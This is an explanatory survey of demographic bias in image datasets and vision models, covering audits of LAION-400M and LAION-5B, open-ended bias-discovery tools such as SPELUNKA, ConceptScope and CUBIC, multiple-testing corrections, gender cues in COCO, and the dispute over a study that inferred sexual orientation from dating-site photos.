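DeVries and colleagues point to two likely causes. ImageNet, COCO and Open Images contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Researchers also collected most such datasets by searching for English words, and searching Flickr for the same thing in Hindi returns visibly different pictures.

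The test itself may have exaggerated the gap. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that about 38% of Dollar Street's labels didn't match the object in the picture, although they relied on a language model to find the mismatches. A straw mat might be labeled "bed" because the family sleeps on it, so a system that correctly answered "mat" could be marked wrong.

Nwatu and colleagues replaced each object's name with a description of its function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a similar model from 2025. However, CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall, so the gap may have narrowed partly because it did worse on richer homes. A prompt that combined the name and the function worked better, clearly improving CLIP's results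 for poorer homes and making them only slightly worse for richer ones.

The income gap also matters for counting people in home scenes. If software fails to recognise a charcoal stove, it may leave out the kitchen around it and so fail to count the woman cooking there.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

Before 2025, audits of the LAION datasets had covered captions, samples or particular subjects such as occupations. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people throughout a September 2022 copy of LAION-400M, which contained about 91% of the original. The copy was incomplete because LAION distributes web addresses rather than pictures, and some of the links had stopped working.

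A detection program called YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pictures in the team's copy | 375.7 million |
| Boxes around people | 276.8 million |
| Boxes at least 30 pixels on each side | 199.9 million, in 107.5 million pictures |

The appendix gives 267.4 million boxes at the second stage instead of 276.8 million, without explaining the difference.

The team set the program to accept uncertain detections so that it would miss fewer people. In a check of 200 pictures, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person and 7.5% had a person without a box. The program found women and men, and people of different skin tones, at similar rates.

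To choose the 30-pixel limit, the researchers shrank labelled pictures until the software's gender labels no longer reliably matched those given by people. The limit removed 28% of the boxes, many of which probably showed people in the background. If women and people with darker skin usually appear smaller in LAION-400M images, as they do in COCO, the limit removed a larger share of them than of other people.

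The researchers then needed a classifier that could work on blurred pictures and half-hidden people. They used three vision-language models to label the gender in 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From these they chose 100,000 pictures for training and testing, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models. A classifier trained on most of these pictures labelled 97% of the test pictures correctly.

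For race and ethnicity, the researchers searched the captions for country names and related words, then collected a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a picture only if all three models assigned it to the category that the search word suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was 87% accurate, but it was trained and tested largely on people whose appearance is typical of a category. It may therefore miss many Latino people whose appearance is less typical.

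### How closely people agree about race

For a harder test, two people labelled 648 pictures, and Girrbach and colleagues compared their answers with the classifier's. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of pictures with matching labels, and *p*ₑ is the proportion that would match by chance, given how often each labeller uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

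For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between a person and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two people. If the labels were spread evenly over the seven categories and "unclear", chance would produce agreement on 12.5% of the pictures, and the two kappas would correspond to agreement on about 68% and 70%.

The classifier thus agreed with a person almost as often as another person did. But human agreement is a weak standard here, because pairs of people disagreed on three pictures in ten. They disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. More training cannot give a classifier the right answer to questions on which people disagree.

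A classifier with a kappa similar to that of human coders can still distort the totals more than they would. A team of coders would make varied mistakes, some of which would cancel out, whereas one classifier repeats the same mistakes across 200 million boxes. This classifier marked White people "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so the White share of the dataset is probably higher than the published figure.

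Gender was much easier to classify. The classifier and the two people never disagreed about whether someone was female or male, only about whether a picture was unclear or mixed.

### Who appears, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. About 28% showed White people, four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. Race or ethnicity was unclear in more than half the boxes, so White people made up over 56% of the boxes with a race or ethnicity label. The team found similar proportions in CC12M, another dataset of pictures from the web.

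The captions also help show which countries' people are underrepresented. They mention China more often than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of the pictures with "China" or "Chinese" in the caption contain a person, compared with 36% for the United States.

To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words, including "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "fraud". They compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its usual share.

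| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The Middle Eastern share of these pictures was therefore about three times its usual level. This is strong evidence of an association in CLIP's training data, but it doesn't mean the captions describe these people as criminals. The list includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", so a matching picture might show a lawyer, a protester or somebody holding a phone battery. The kind of website could also matter. If most pictures of Middle Eastern people came from news sites and most pictures of White people came from shops, crime words would appear more often beside Middle Eastern people even if news sites treated both groups alike. A comparison within news sites would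 test this.

The researchers also used a program called VADER, which scores text by its positive and negative words. After they removed neutral captions, 33% of the remaining captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. The figure for images of Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial or ethnic group.

A program trained to detect hate speech gave higher scores to captions on images of women, and many of the highest-scoring captions accompanied sexual content. The program was trained mainly on hate speech about women and immigrants, so it may be worse at detecting hatred of men. Even so, researchers using only VADER would have concluded that the captions favour women.

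### Themes for groups defined by gender and race together

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes that distinguish 14 groups, such as Black women and East Asian men. They had a vision-language model write a description of each person and turned the descriptions into embeddings. They trained sparse autoencoders, models that break each embedding into a few recurring features, and matched these features to a list of 2,392 topics. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithmic measure of association, to find the topics most distinctive of each group.

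For Middle Eastern men, the themes included Islam, weapons and the military. For Black men, they included basketball, football and assault or injury. Themes for White women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, while those for White men included ice hockey, ageing and management. Themes for Southeast Asian people of both genders related to food and markets or work. The researchers worry that such associations portray the Middle East as a war zone and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped.

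The researchers grouped several topics associated with Black women under the theme "sports/gymnastics". The topics were "curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", which in descriptions of how women look may well refer to curly hair, hoop earrings and finger rings. The team did catch a similar mistake for Southeast Asian people, where "Java (programming language)" stood for the Indonesian island.

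Themes such as cricket for South Asian men also partly result from the method, because the race classifier was trained on pictures whose captions named particular countries. The model that wrote the descriptions could have added stereotypes too. It used crime words nearly three times as often for men as for women, though in no more than about 0.3% of descriptions for any group.

### From the dataset to the models

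With labels for the whole dataset, Girrbach and colleagues could test how closely a model's gender associations follow its training data. They started with the social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had searched for on Google and kept the 2,261 that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each category, such as "sailor", they took the pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the proportion that showed women.

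They then measured the same category in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The calculation takes the embedding of the word and compares it with the embeddings of two sets of pictures, one of women and one of men:

*d* = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

A positive score means the model places the word closer to pictures of women. The researchers plotted each category's score against women's share in the data, 2,261 points in all, and fitted a straight line through them. The squared correlation, *R*², was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures of women and men they used, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself.

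The researchers prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, with "a picture of a" followed by each category. They kept pictures of a single person and calculated the share that showed women. *R*² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Across all these results, they report that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

*R*² measures only how well the line predicts differences between categories, so this result does not mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias and the models added the rest.

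| Category | Women's share in the training data | Women's share in the model's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 40% | 20% |
| Neighbour | 50% | 50% |
| Dancer | 60% | 80% |

A straight line fits these three points perfectly, so *R*² is 1, yet the model has tripled the gap between sailors and dancers. The researchers suggest that the unexplained part may include amplification. But amplification this regular would be in the explained part, so *R*² can't be used to measure how much bias a model adds.

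The remaining 30–40% probably has several causes. A word can become associated with men indirectly, by often appearing with another word that appears with men. The relationship may also be curved. Stable Diffusion seems to push categories towards all women or all men, and many categories with mostly women in the data still produced mostly men. But fitting curves instead of straight lines raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points, so curvature of that kind explains little. Labelling errors would also weaken the fit, as would Stable Diffusion's training on subsets of the larger LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M.

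The fit is strong evidence that these models' gender associations resemble those in the data, but it doesn't prove that this dataset produced them. Other collections from the web have similar patterns, so a model trained on one of them might fit almost as well. To test cause and effect, researchers would need to change the mix of women and men in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its associations changed by the predicted amount. The result for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who weren't White.

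### Audits in 2026

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) audited a sample from the two main parts of LAION-5B, using a version its makers released in 2024 after removing harmful content. The researchers tried about a million links but could download only 464,161 pictures, in which they found 79,902 usable faces. Their margin of error of about half a percentage point covers chance differences between samples but not the missing pictures. If news photographs disappear from the web faster than stock photographs, for example, the mix of people in the sample will differ from that in the original dataset.

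The choice of software made a far bigger difference than half a point. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace, which had done worse than chance in Luo and colleagues' test, labelled more than 70% male. Both classifiers labelled more faces male than female, and Girrbach and colleagues also found more men than women in LAION-400M, so it is fairly certain that men outnumber women in the dataset, but not by how much. In both classifiers' results, women were overrepresented among younger adults and men among older ones.

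Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report that angry faces were disproportionately male and happy faces disproportionately female. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, the association was 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness. They argue that these patterns are part of the dataset because they appeared with both FairFace and DeepFace, but those programs supplied only the gender labels. A single program labelled all the emotions, and it had been 66.4% accurate in an earlier test. If it tends to mislabel neutral men as angry, changing the gender classifier will not reveal the error. People would need to label a sample of the expressions, preferably without being able to tell each person's gender.

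Some developers now build such checks into the dataset itself. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, instructs a model to record the number of people in each picture, their predominant gender and age, their average skin tone and their body types. The model must answer "unknown" when the evidence is unclear, and must not guess a culture from colours alone. These labels would let a user find skews before training a model, but they describe each picture as a whole. A photograph of a male surgeon with a female nurse would be labelled "mixed", so the labels couldn't show which of them was the surgeon.

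## Searching for stereotypes nobody named in advance

Most audits start with a list of things to count, so they can find only the stereotypes that somebody thought to list. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, compares this approach to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. The list of crime words in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, for example, could not have revealed the link between Southeast Asian people and food, which the researchers found only with a more open method.

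Since 2025, several teams have built software that generates its own list of things to compare. Some of these programs search for patterns in a collection of pictures, and others in a model.

### What a model ranks first

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected patterns in the pictures that a vision-language model ranks highest for a search word. It starts with a set of similar pictures, such as faces, and follows five steps.

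1. A captioning program writes a description of each picture.
2. A language model picks out the objects, descriptions and settings in each caption, such as "glasses" or "blurry background".
3. Another program groups words with the same meaning, such as "television" and "TVs". Anything that appears fewer than ten times drops out.
4. The model under audit ranks all the pictures by how well they match a search word, such as "good".
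5. The researchers compare how often each thing appears in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole set.

The result for each thing *e* is a shift:

Δ(*e*) = *p*ₜₒₚ(*e*) − *p*ₐₗₗ(*e*)

Here *p*ₜₒₚ is the proportion of top-ranked pictures whose captions mention the thing, and *p*ₐₗₗ is the proportion in the whole set. Suppose the captions mention a smile for 300 of all 2,000 pictures (15%) and for 30 of the top 100 (30%). The shift is then 15 percentage points.

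Some shifts will be due to chance, so the researchers use a bootstrap test. A computer draws pictures at random from the original set, sometimes drawing the same one more than once, and recalculates the shift. It does this 1,000 times. The researchers keep a finding if the middle 95% of the recalculated shifts are all above zero or all below it. They usually also require a shift of at least five percentage points.

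They used this method to test Apple's AIMv2 model on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. When they searched for "good", smiling faces were more common among the top results than in the whole collection. A photograph can't show whether someone is good, so the model had to rank the faces by other features, apparently including smiles.

Every picture in FairFace shows a person, yet among AIMv2's top results for "person", captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 points more common and those mentioning an Asian man were 16.9 points more common. An auditor who expected the model to treat white people as typical might never have looked for this pattern.

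These results describe how the model ranks images, not what the collection contains. If every face in a collection were smiling, every top result would also show a smiling face, and the shift would be zero.

The researchers also ran a test whose answer they knew. They converted half of a set of television photographs to black and white, then had a CLIP model rank the set for the word "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was black and white, and SPELUNKA correctly identified this as the largest shift.

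### Checking the findings on a second collection

Parent and colleagues then repeated the search for "person" on UTKFace, another collection of faces. They could compare 15 findings, each pairing a word with a model, and 14 had the same sign in both collections. These are four of the 15 findings.

| Word in the captions | Model | Shift in FairFace | Shift in UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | AIMv2 | +18.7 points | +16.8 points |
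| Smiling | AIMv2 | +12.3 points | +6.0 points |
| Shirt | A CLIP model from OpenAI | +6.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Smiling | A CLIP model trained on LAION data | −8.7 points | +2.0 points |

If all 15 findings were flukes, only about half should have kept their sign. If they were also independent, the chance of at least 14 keeping it would be about one in 2,000. They aren't fully independent, since seven come from AIMv2 and three involve smiling, but most of them are probably not flukes.

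Having the same sign is a lenient standard for agreement, however. The shift for "shirt" counted as agreement even though it almost disappeared in the second collection. The result for Asian women is much more convincing because it was large in both collections.

### Listing what a collection contains

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, describe the collection itself, and they use a sparse autoencoder instead of captions. An autoencoder is a model that turns its input into another list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from that list. In a sparse autoencoder, the list can be very long, but only a few of its entries can be active for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give one version of the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

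*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

Here *x* is the original embedding, *x̂* is the rebuilt version and *z* is the list in between. The first term measures the error in rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which penalizes the model for using many of them, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Because the model has to rebuild each input from a few entries, an entry often comes to represent one recurring thing, such as sand or a beard, without anyone specifying it in advance.

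Choi and Lim used CLIP to turn small squares of each ImageNet picture into embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They trained an autoencoder with 32,768 entries on these embeddings, then removed the entries that never responded strongly and those that responded to too many pictures. This left 3,103 usable concepts. GPT-4o named each one from the five pictures that activated it most, for about $7 in total.

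The names are only approximate. GPT-4o called one concept "knitted fringe", while another model called it "textured".

The next step separates the concepts that define a category from those that merely accompany it. The software covers the part of a picture where a concept is active, then uses CLIP to measure how well the rest matches the category's name. In an example for "freight car", covering the train lowered the match from 0.25 to 0.20, while covering the graffiti made almost no difference. Choi and Lim therefore call the train a target concept and the graffiti a context concept. They call a context concept a bias if its strength in the category's pictures is at least one standard deviation above the average for that category's context concepts.

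They found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches and only 15% underwater. The category "ice skating rink" was linked to New York City, and "bridegroom" to East Asian settings, an association few people auditing ImageNet would have thought to check for.

Choi and Lim's rule for bias is loose, though. It compares a concept's frequency with that of other concepts in the same category, not with its own frequency elsewhere in the collection. A concept that is fairly common in every category could therefore count as a bias in all of them. The rule will also usually flag some concept even when a category's pictures are varied, so the average of 2.45 biases per category doesn't measure how skewed a collection is.

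A more serious problem for research on stereotypes is that ConceptScope uses CLIP to help determine what defines a category. If CLIP associates "nurse" with women, covering the woman in a picture could lower the picture's match with "nurse". ConceptScope might then classify being a woman as part of what defines a nurse, and the stereotype would not appear among the biases.

Choi and Lim tested for this kind of problem by pasting albatrosses onto pictures of oceans and forests. CLIP matched the word "albatross" better to the ocean pictures, but their method still correctly treated the ocean as context. Three versions of CLIP also gave very similar classifications. These results are reassuring for birds, but all three versions learned from captioned web pictures and may share the same gender associations.

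### Finding what sways a classifier

*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) searches for things that influence a classifier when they shouldn't. The classifiers sort CLIP embeddings into two categories, such as people with and without glasses. If most people with glasses in the training pictures were blond, a classifier might learn to treat blond hair as evidence of glasses.

CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, so the researchers can test for this with words alone. They take the embedding of "person" and the embedding of "person" with "blond" added. They then measure whether the step from one to the other leads towards the "glasses" side of the classifier's boundary or away from it:

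cos α = *n* · (*t*₊ − *t*) / ‖*t*₊ − *t*‖

In this formula, *t* is the embedding of "person", *t*₊ is the embedding with "blond" added, and *n* is an arrow of length one at right angles to the boundary. The score runs from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which of the two categories the added word pushes towards.

The researchers calculate this score for about 160,000 words and phrases taken from picture captions. A language model then removes legitimate clues, such as "spectacles" for glasses, and the strongest remaining phrases are the classifier's suspected biases. Such biases often come from the image collection used to train the classifier. Unlike many earlier methods, this one can find a problem before the classifier has made any visible mistakes.

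To test CUBIC, Méndez and colleagues made more than 4,000 deliberately skewed versions of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they gave CUBIC a short list of possible influences, the strongest one was among its top five answers 73% of the time. Without a list, this fell to 37%, compared with 14% for an earlier method that searches the captions of misclassified pictures.

The size of a score is also hard to interpret. A bird classifier that hardly used water backgrounds scored 0.045 for them, while one that clearly used them as evidence for land birds scored −0.002. In the researchers' tests, the scores were good at showing which of two classifiers relied more on a given thing, but they are less useful for deciding whether a single classifier relies on it at all.

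The phrases can be oddly specific too. One of the strongest for water birds was "presidential yacht", probably because yachts are on water.

### What captions get wrong or leave out

Captioning programs make mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these can't reverse the direction of a shift. Let α be the proportion of pictures containing something in which the captioner mentions it, and β the proportion of pictures without it in which the captioner mentions it anyway. On average, the measured shift is

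Δₘₑₐₛᵤᵣₑd = (α − β) × Δₜᵣᵤₑ

The factor α − β equals Se + Sp − 1, so it shrinks the shift but keeps its sign as long as α is larger than β.

The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the whole set. This is a strong assumption because the pictures a model ranks highest may be easier to describe than the others. If a model ranks large, clear faces higher, for example, the captioner will probably detect a larger share of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures than in the whole set. This would be a differential error, which can reverse a finding.

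| | Top-ranked pictures | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| People who are smiling | 30% | 40% |
| Proportion of those smiles that the captioner mentions | 80% | 50% |
| Captions that mention a smile | 24% | 20% |

In this invented example, smiles are ten points less common among the top results, but the captions make them look four points more common. Repeating the study on a second collection might not reveal the problem, because the captioner could make the same mistakes there. Parent and colleagues compared three captioners and found that the shifts mostly went in the same direction. This helps, but all three could be better at describing clear faces. Having people label a sample of pictures from both sets would be a stronger check.

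A captioner can also leave things out. Choi and Lim tested two captioners on pictures whose contents, such as textures, emotions and actions, were known. On average, captions from BLIP-2 included 37% of the features the researchers were looking for, and those from LLaVA-NeXT included 59%. One caption described a man who was fishing as standing in the grass near a river. Another described blond hair as "light-colored".

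The sparse autoencoder found 74%, but the comparison favoured it because Choi and Lim used labelled pictures to choose the best entry and cut-off for each feature, while the captioners were not tuned this way. Newer captioners may also include more detail. Even so, a search based on captions can't find a pattern in something the captions leave out.

Omissions in captions could be especially misleading for race. If a captioner writes "Asian woman" but describes a white woman as just "woman", the search can find a shift towards Asian women but not one towards white women.

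Captioning models may also describe the same pose differently in women and men, as GPT-4 may have done with film posters. *Strike a POSE* (2026), which studies AI-generated pictures of women and men at work, instructs its model to call everyone "the person", describe only what is visible, and not infer traits such as competence or attractiveness. These instructions are a sensible precaution, but they don't hide the person's apparent gender from the model.

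### Why thousands of tests produce false alarms

An open-ended search can test thousands of concepts at once, and some will seem to differ between groups by chance. If a researcher tests 5,000 concepts at the 5% significance level and none of them really differs, about 250 will still appear to differ.

Many findings can be false even when some differences are real. Carlson gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which 100 really differ. Testing each at the 5% level would at best find all 100, but it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the 595 findings would be false. Someone reading the list would probably notice the findings that fit a familiar stereotype, and could easily invent an explanation for them.

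Statisticians have developed several corrections, which differ in how many false alarms they allow.

| Correction | What it limits | Example with 5,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The chance of even one false alarm | Each p-value must be below 0.00001 |
| *k*-familywise error rate | The chance of *k* or more false alarms | At most a 5% chance of ten or more |
| False discovery rate | The average share of findings that are false | With a limit of 10%, about ten false findings in every 100 |

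The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It is a poor choice for a first search because it is so strict that it may miss many real patterns. To control the false discovery rate instead, researchers usually rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each one its own cutoff. With 5,000 tests and a false discovery rate of 10%, the cutoff for the tenth smallest p-value is 10/5,000 × 0.10, or 0.0002. The researchers find the largest p-value that is below its cutoff, then keep that finding and all those with smaller p-values.

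Overlapping concepts make the corrections harder to apply. If a sample happens to contain too many cheerful women, "smiling", "teeth" and "happy" may produce false alarms together. Some corrections assume that the tests are independent or related in particular ways, so Carlson prefers methods that estimate from the data how the tests are related. He has applied them only to text so far.

Parent and colleagues don't report any correction of this kind. Their minimum shift of five points will remove many false alarms about rare things but few about common ones. If something appears in 20% of a collection, then roughly one time in 20, chance alone will move its share of the top 100 results by about eight points or more. They also tested five models, so each word had five chances to produce a finding.

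Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that choosing features because they correlate with a label is especially vulnerable to this problem, and that the usual checks on features don't control the false discovery rate.

### Confirming a discovery on unseen pictures

A pattern found by searching a set of pictures can't be independently tested on those same pictures. The simplest solution is to divide the collection at random before anyone looks at it. The researcher searches one half, writes down the patterns and their directions, and tests only those on the other half.

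If the first half produced 250 false alarms, only about six would be significant at the 5% level and in the same direction in the second half. A correction for 250 tests would remove nearly all of those. All copies of a photograph, and preferably all pictures of the same person, should go in the same half, because otherwise the two halves aren't independent.

The list of concepts can also introduce bias if researchers add or merge concepts after seeing which ones produce large gaps. *Strike a POSE* fixes the list before comparing women with men, and subtracts the gap that appears when the prompt names no occupation. For example, if women wore more necklaces than men in every kind of picture, necklaces would not count as part of how the model portrays female doctors.

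A new half of the same collection has the same peculiarities as the first. If most of ImageNet's photos of bridegrooms came from a few websites, for example, the link with East Asian settings would appear in both halves. A different collection is therefore a harder test, which is the main strength of Parent and colleagues' check on UTKFace.

Researchers can confirm a discovery with a different method from the one that made it. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody had thought of, but simpler methods are often better at detecting known ones. Once an autoencoder has found a concept such as "East Asian wedding", people or a better classifier can label new pictures for it directly. This would show any mistake the autoencoder had made about the pictures.

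### Deciding what an association means

Even a confirmed association may be a stereotype, a fact about the world or an accident of data collection. Parent and colleagues say their method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful. Choi and Lim's software automatically applies the label "bias", but the label means only that something is prominent and isn't needed to recognise the category.

By that definition, beaches are a bias in pictures of leatherback turtles. These turtles spend most of their lives at sea, but females come ashore to lay eggs, and people can easily photograph them there. The pattern reflects where people take photographs and could make a classifier worse at recognising turtles underwater, but it isn't a social stereotype.

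The link between "good" and smiling is harder to classify, because it isn't a generalisation about a social group but could still affect one. Women smile more than men in many collections of photographs, so a search for "good" could return more women even if the model didn't directly associate women with goodness.

Researchers can check whether an association is an accident of one collection by repeating the search on pictures from other sources, and whether it reflects a fact by comparing the pictures with measured figures. To show that it matches a stereotype, they need evidence of what people believe, such as Guilbeault and colleagues' survey of which gender people expected in each social category. An association can be both accurate and a stereotype.

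In some methods, part of this judgement is made before the search begins. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose 12,848 attributes that might bias a model and to score the social impact of each from 1 to 5. It kept only the 3,857 that scored above 3. This discarded about 70% of the candidates before testing, including any whose social impact GPT-4o had underestimated.

CUBIC's filter for legitimate clues carries a similar risk. For a classifier that separates nurses from doctors, the filter should remove "scrubs" if only the nurses wear them. But if the language model classified "woman" as related to nursing, the filter would also remove the stereotype the researchers were looking for.

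## Training a model to tell groups apart and examining which cues it used

An open-ended search compares groups on one concept at a time, so it can miss a difference made up of many small differences in pose, lighting and colour. Researchers can instead train a model to guess a person's group from the whole picture. If the model beats chance on pictures it wasn't trained on, the pictures differ between the groups in some way. They then hide or alter parts of the pictures to find out what differs.

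Most of these studies score a model by its AUC, short for area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the model correctly ranks two pictures, one drawn at random from each group. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. A model that answered "man" for everyone in COCO, the dataset of everyday scenes, would be right about 69% of the time because most of the people are labelled male, but its AUC would be 50%.

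Researchers can test the trained model on altered pictures to see which cues it relies on. They can also train a new model on those pictures to see whether the remaining parts contain any information about the group, even if the first model never used it.

### Gender cues in COCO and Open Images

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on many altered versions of COCO and Open Images to look for "gender artifacts". They define these as visual cues that correlate with a gender label, that a classifier can learn and that people can understand. The labels record perceived gender.

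| What the classifier could use | AUC in COCO | AUC in Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The picture with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8% | 63.0% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Only the size and position of the rectangle | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Only the picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because three numbers can't show a face, a body or an object. Meister and colleagues think the classifier was using the green of sports fields, where many of the men were, and the lighter skin of women photographed close up. When they shrank the COCO pictures to 28 pixels on each side, a classifier still scored 61.9% on colour pictures but only 51.9% on black-and-white ones.

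The scores can't be added up to show how much each cue contributes, because the cues overlap. Removing the background from COCO pictures lowered the score only from 93.4% to 92.7%, although the background was informative when the person was hidden. The rectangle shows roughly how large the person is, so part of the 70.8% may come from the person's size rather than the surroundings.

The list of objects is more useful for studying stereotypes. In COCO, skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest clues that a person was labelled male, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest clues that a person was labelled female. Even ten objects chosen at random gave a score of 58.0%.

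Some of these links may come from COCO's caption writers, who often guessed that tiny figures, such as distant snowboarders, were men. Such guesses could also help explain why people labelled male took up less of the picture, 13% on average compared with 18% for those labelled female. The REVISE audit of COCO reported the opposite. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is good evidence about how large women appear.

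A classifier trained on COCO pictures with the person hidden also scored 60.7% on similar pictures from Open Images, so at least some of the cues are common to both datasets. Captions can't explain the whole result, because the Open Images labels come from annotators who looked at each person.

### Whether the cues can be removed

Some developers try to stop models learning gender stereotypes by hiding people or erasing whatever reveals their gender. Meister and colleagues tested a popular method that trains a network to delete such cues, and found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels came from the background. The background fills most of a typical picture, so even random deletion would take most of its pixels from there. It matters more that the method deleted about a fifth of the background, including objects and scenery that a model might need to recognise.

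Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible. The evidence supports this if the aim is to remove every cue. But hiding the person lowered the score in COCO by more than 20 points, and the study didn't test whether the remaining cues would harm anyone. The researchers say that some cues may be acceptable, and want dataset makers to decide which ones. They also recommend using methods that openly take gender into account and reporting accuracy separately for each group.

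The results are further evidence that gender classifiers use the setting as a clue. A classifier may label a person "female" partly because they are standing still in a city street.

### The study of faces from a dating site

The same uncertainty caused a bitter dispute over a study that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018. They used 35,326 pictures of white men and women from an American dating site. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into an embedding, and a simple statistical model used the embedding to guess whether the person was gay or straight. The percentages below show how often the algorithm or human judges, given one gay and one straight person, correctly identified which was which.

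| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, one picture of each person | 81% | 71% |
| Algorithm, five pictures of each person | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges, one picture of each person | 61% | 54% |

Two American LGBTQ organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the study "junk science". In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang say they published it to warn gay people about a threat to their privacy.

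The dispute is about what the accuracy means. Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and that lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked these facial differences to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to unusually low or high levels of male hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. They also noted differences in grooming, such as less eye make-up on lesbians.

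Their measure of femininity doesn't separate the two explanations. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, they trained another network to tell women from men and used its estimate of how likely a face was to be female as the measure. Make-up or a haircut could raise that estimate without any difference in bone structure.

### Seven questions about self-presentation

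In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation, then used the answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian.

The simplest rule for telling a lesbian from a straight woman used only eyeshadow. If just one of the two wore it, the rule labelled her as the straight woman, and otherwise it chose at random. This was right 63% of the time. Asking the women six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking how they looked in glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%, one point below the algorithm's score from a single picture. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

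They also questioned Wang and Kosinski's suggestion that hormones might explain why gay men had less facial hair and lighter skin. In the survey, young men attracted to men were less likely to have beards or moustaches, but those in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, a pattern that fits fashion better than hormones. Straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, where they would get more sun.

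Even a face's apparent shape depends on the camera angle. A selfie taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men take more pictures from that angle.

The survey shows that habits of self-presentation are enough to reach 70% accuracy for women, but it doesn't show that the algorithm used them. It also has no comparable result for men, whose orientation the algorithm guessed more accurately. The idea about camera angles came from looking at averaged faces, but *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) later found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation. The models' predictions also held up when people deliberately changed their make-up, glasses or facial hair, so no single item of grooming is likely to explain the accuracy.

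### What remains without the face

In *Where Do We Come From?*, Dawei Wang (2022) repeated the study with new dating-site pictures of 5,124 men and 10,340 women. Wang then retrained the model on pictures with more and more of the centre covered, and on pictures blurred until only the average red, green and blue remained.

| What the model could use | AUC for men | AUC for women |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cropped picture | 66.2% | 70.2% |
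| The outer half, with the face covered | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| A thin border, about 3% of the picture | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Only the average red, green and blue | 56.3% | 52.9% |

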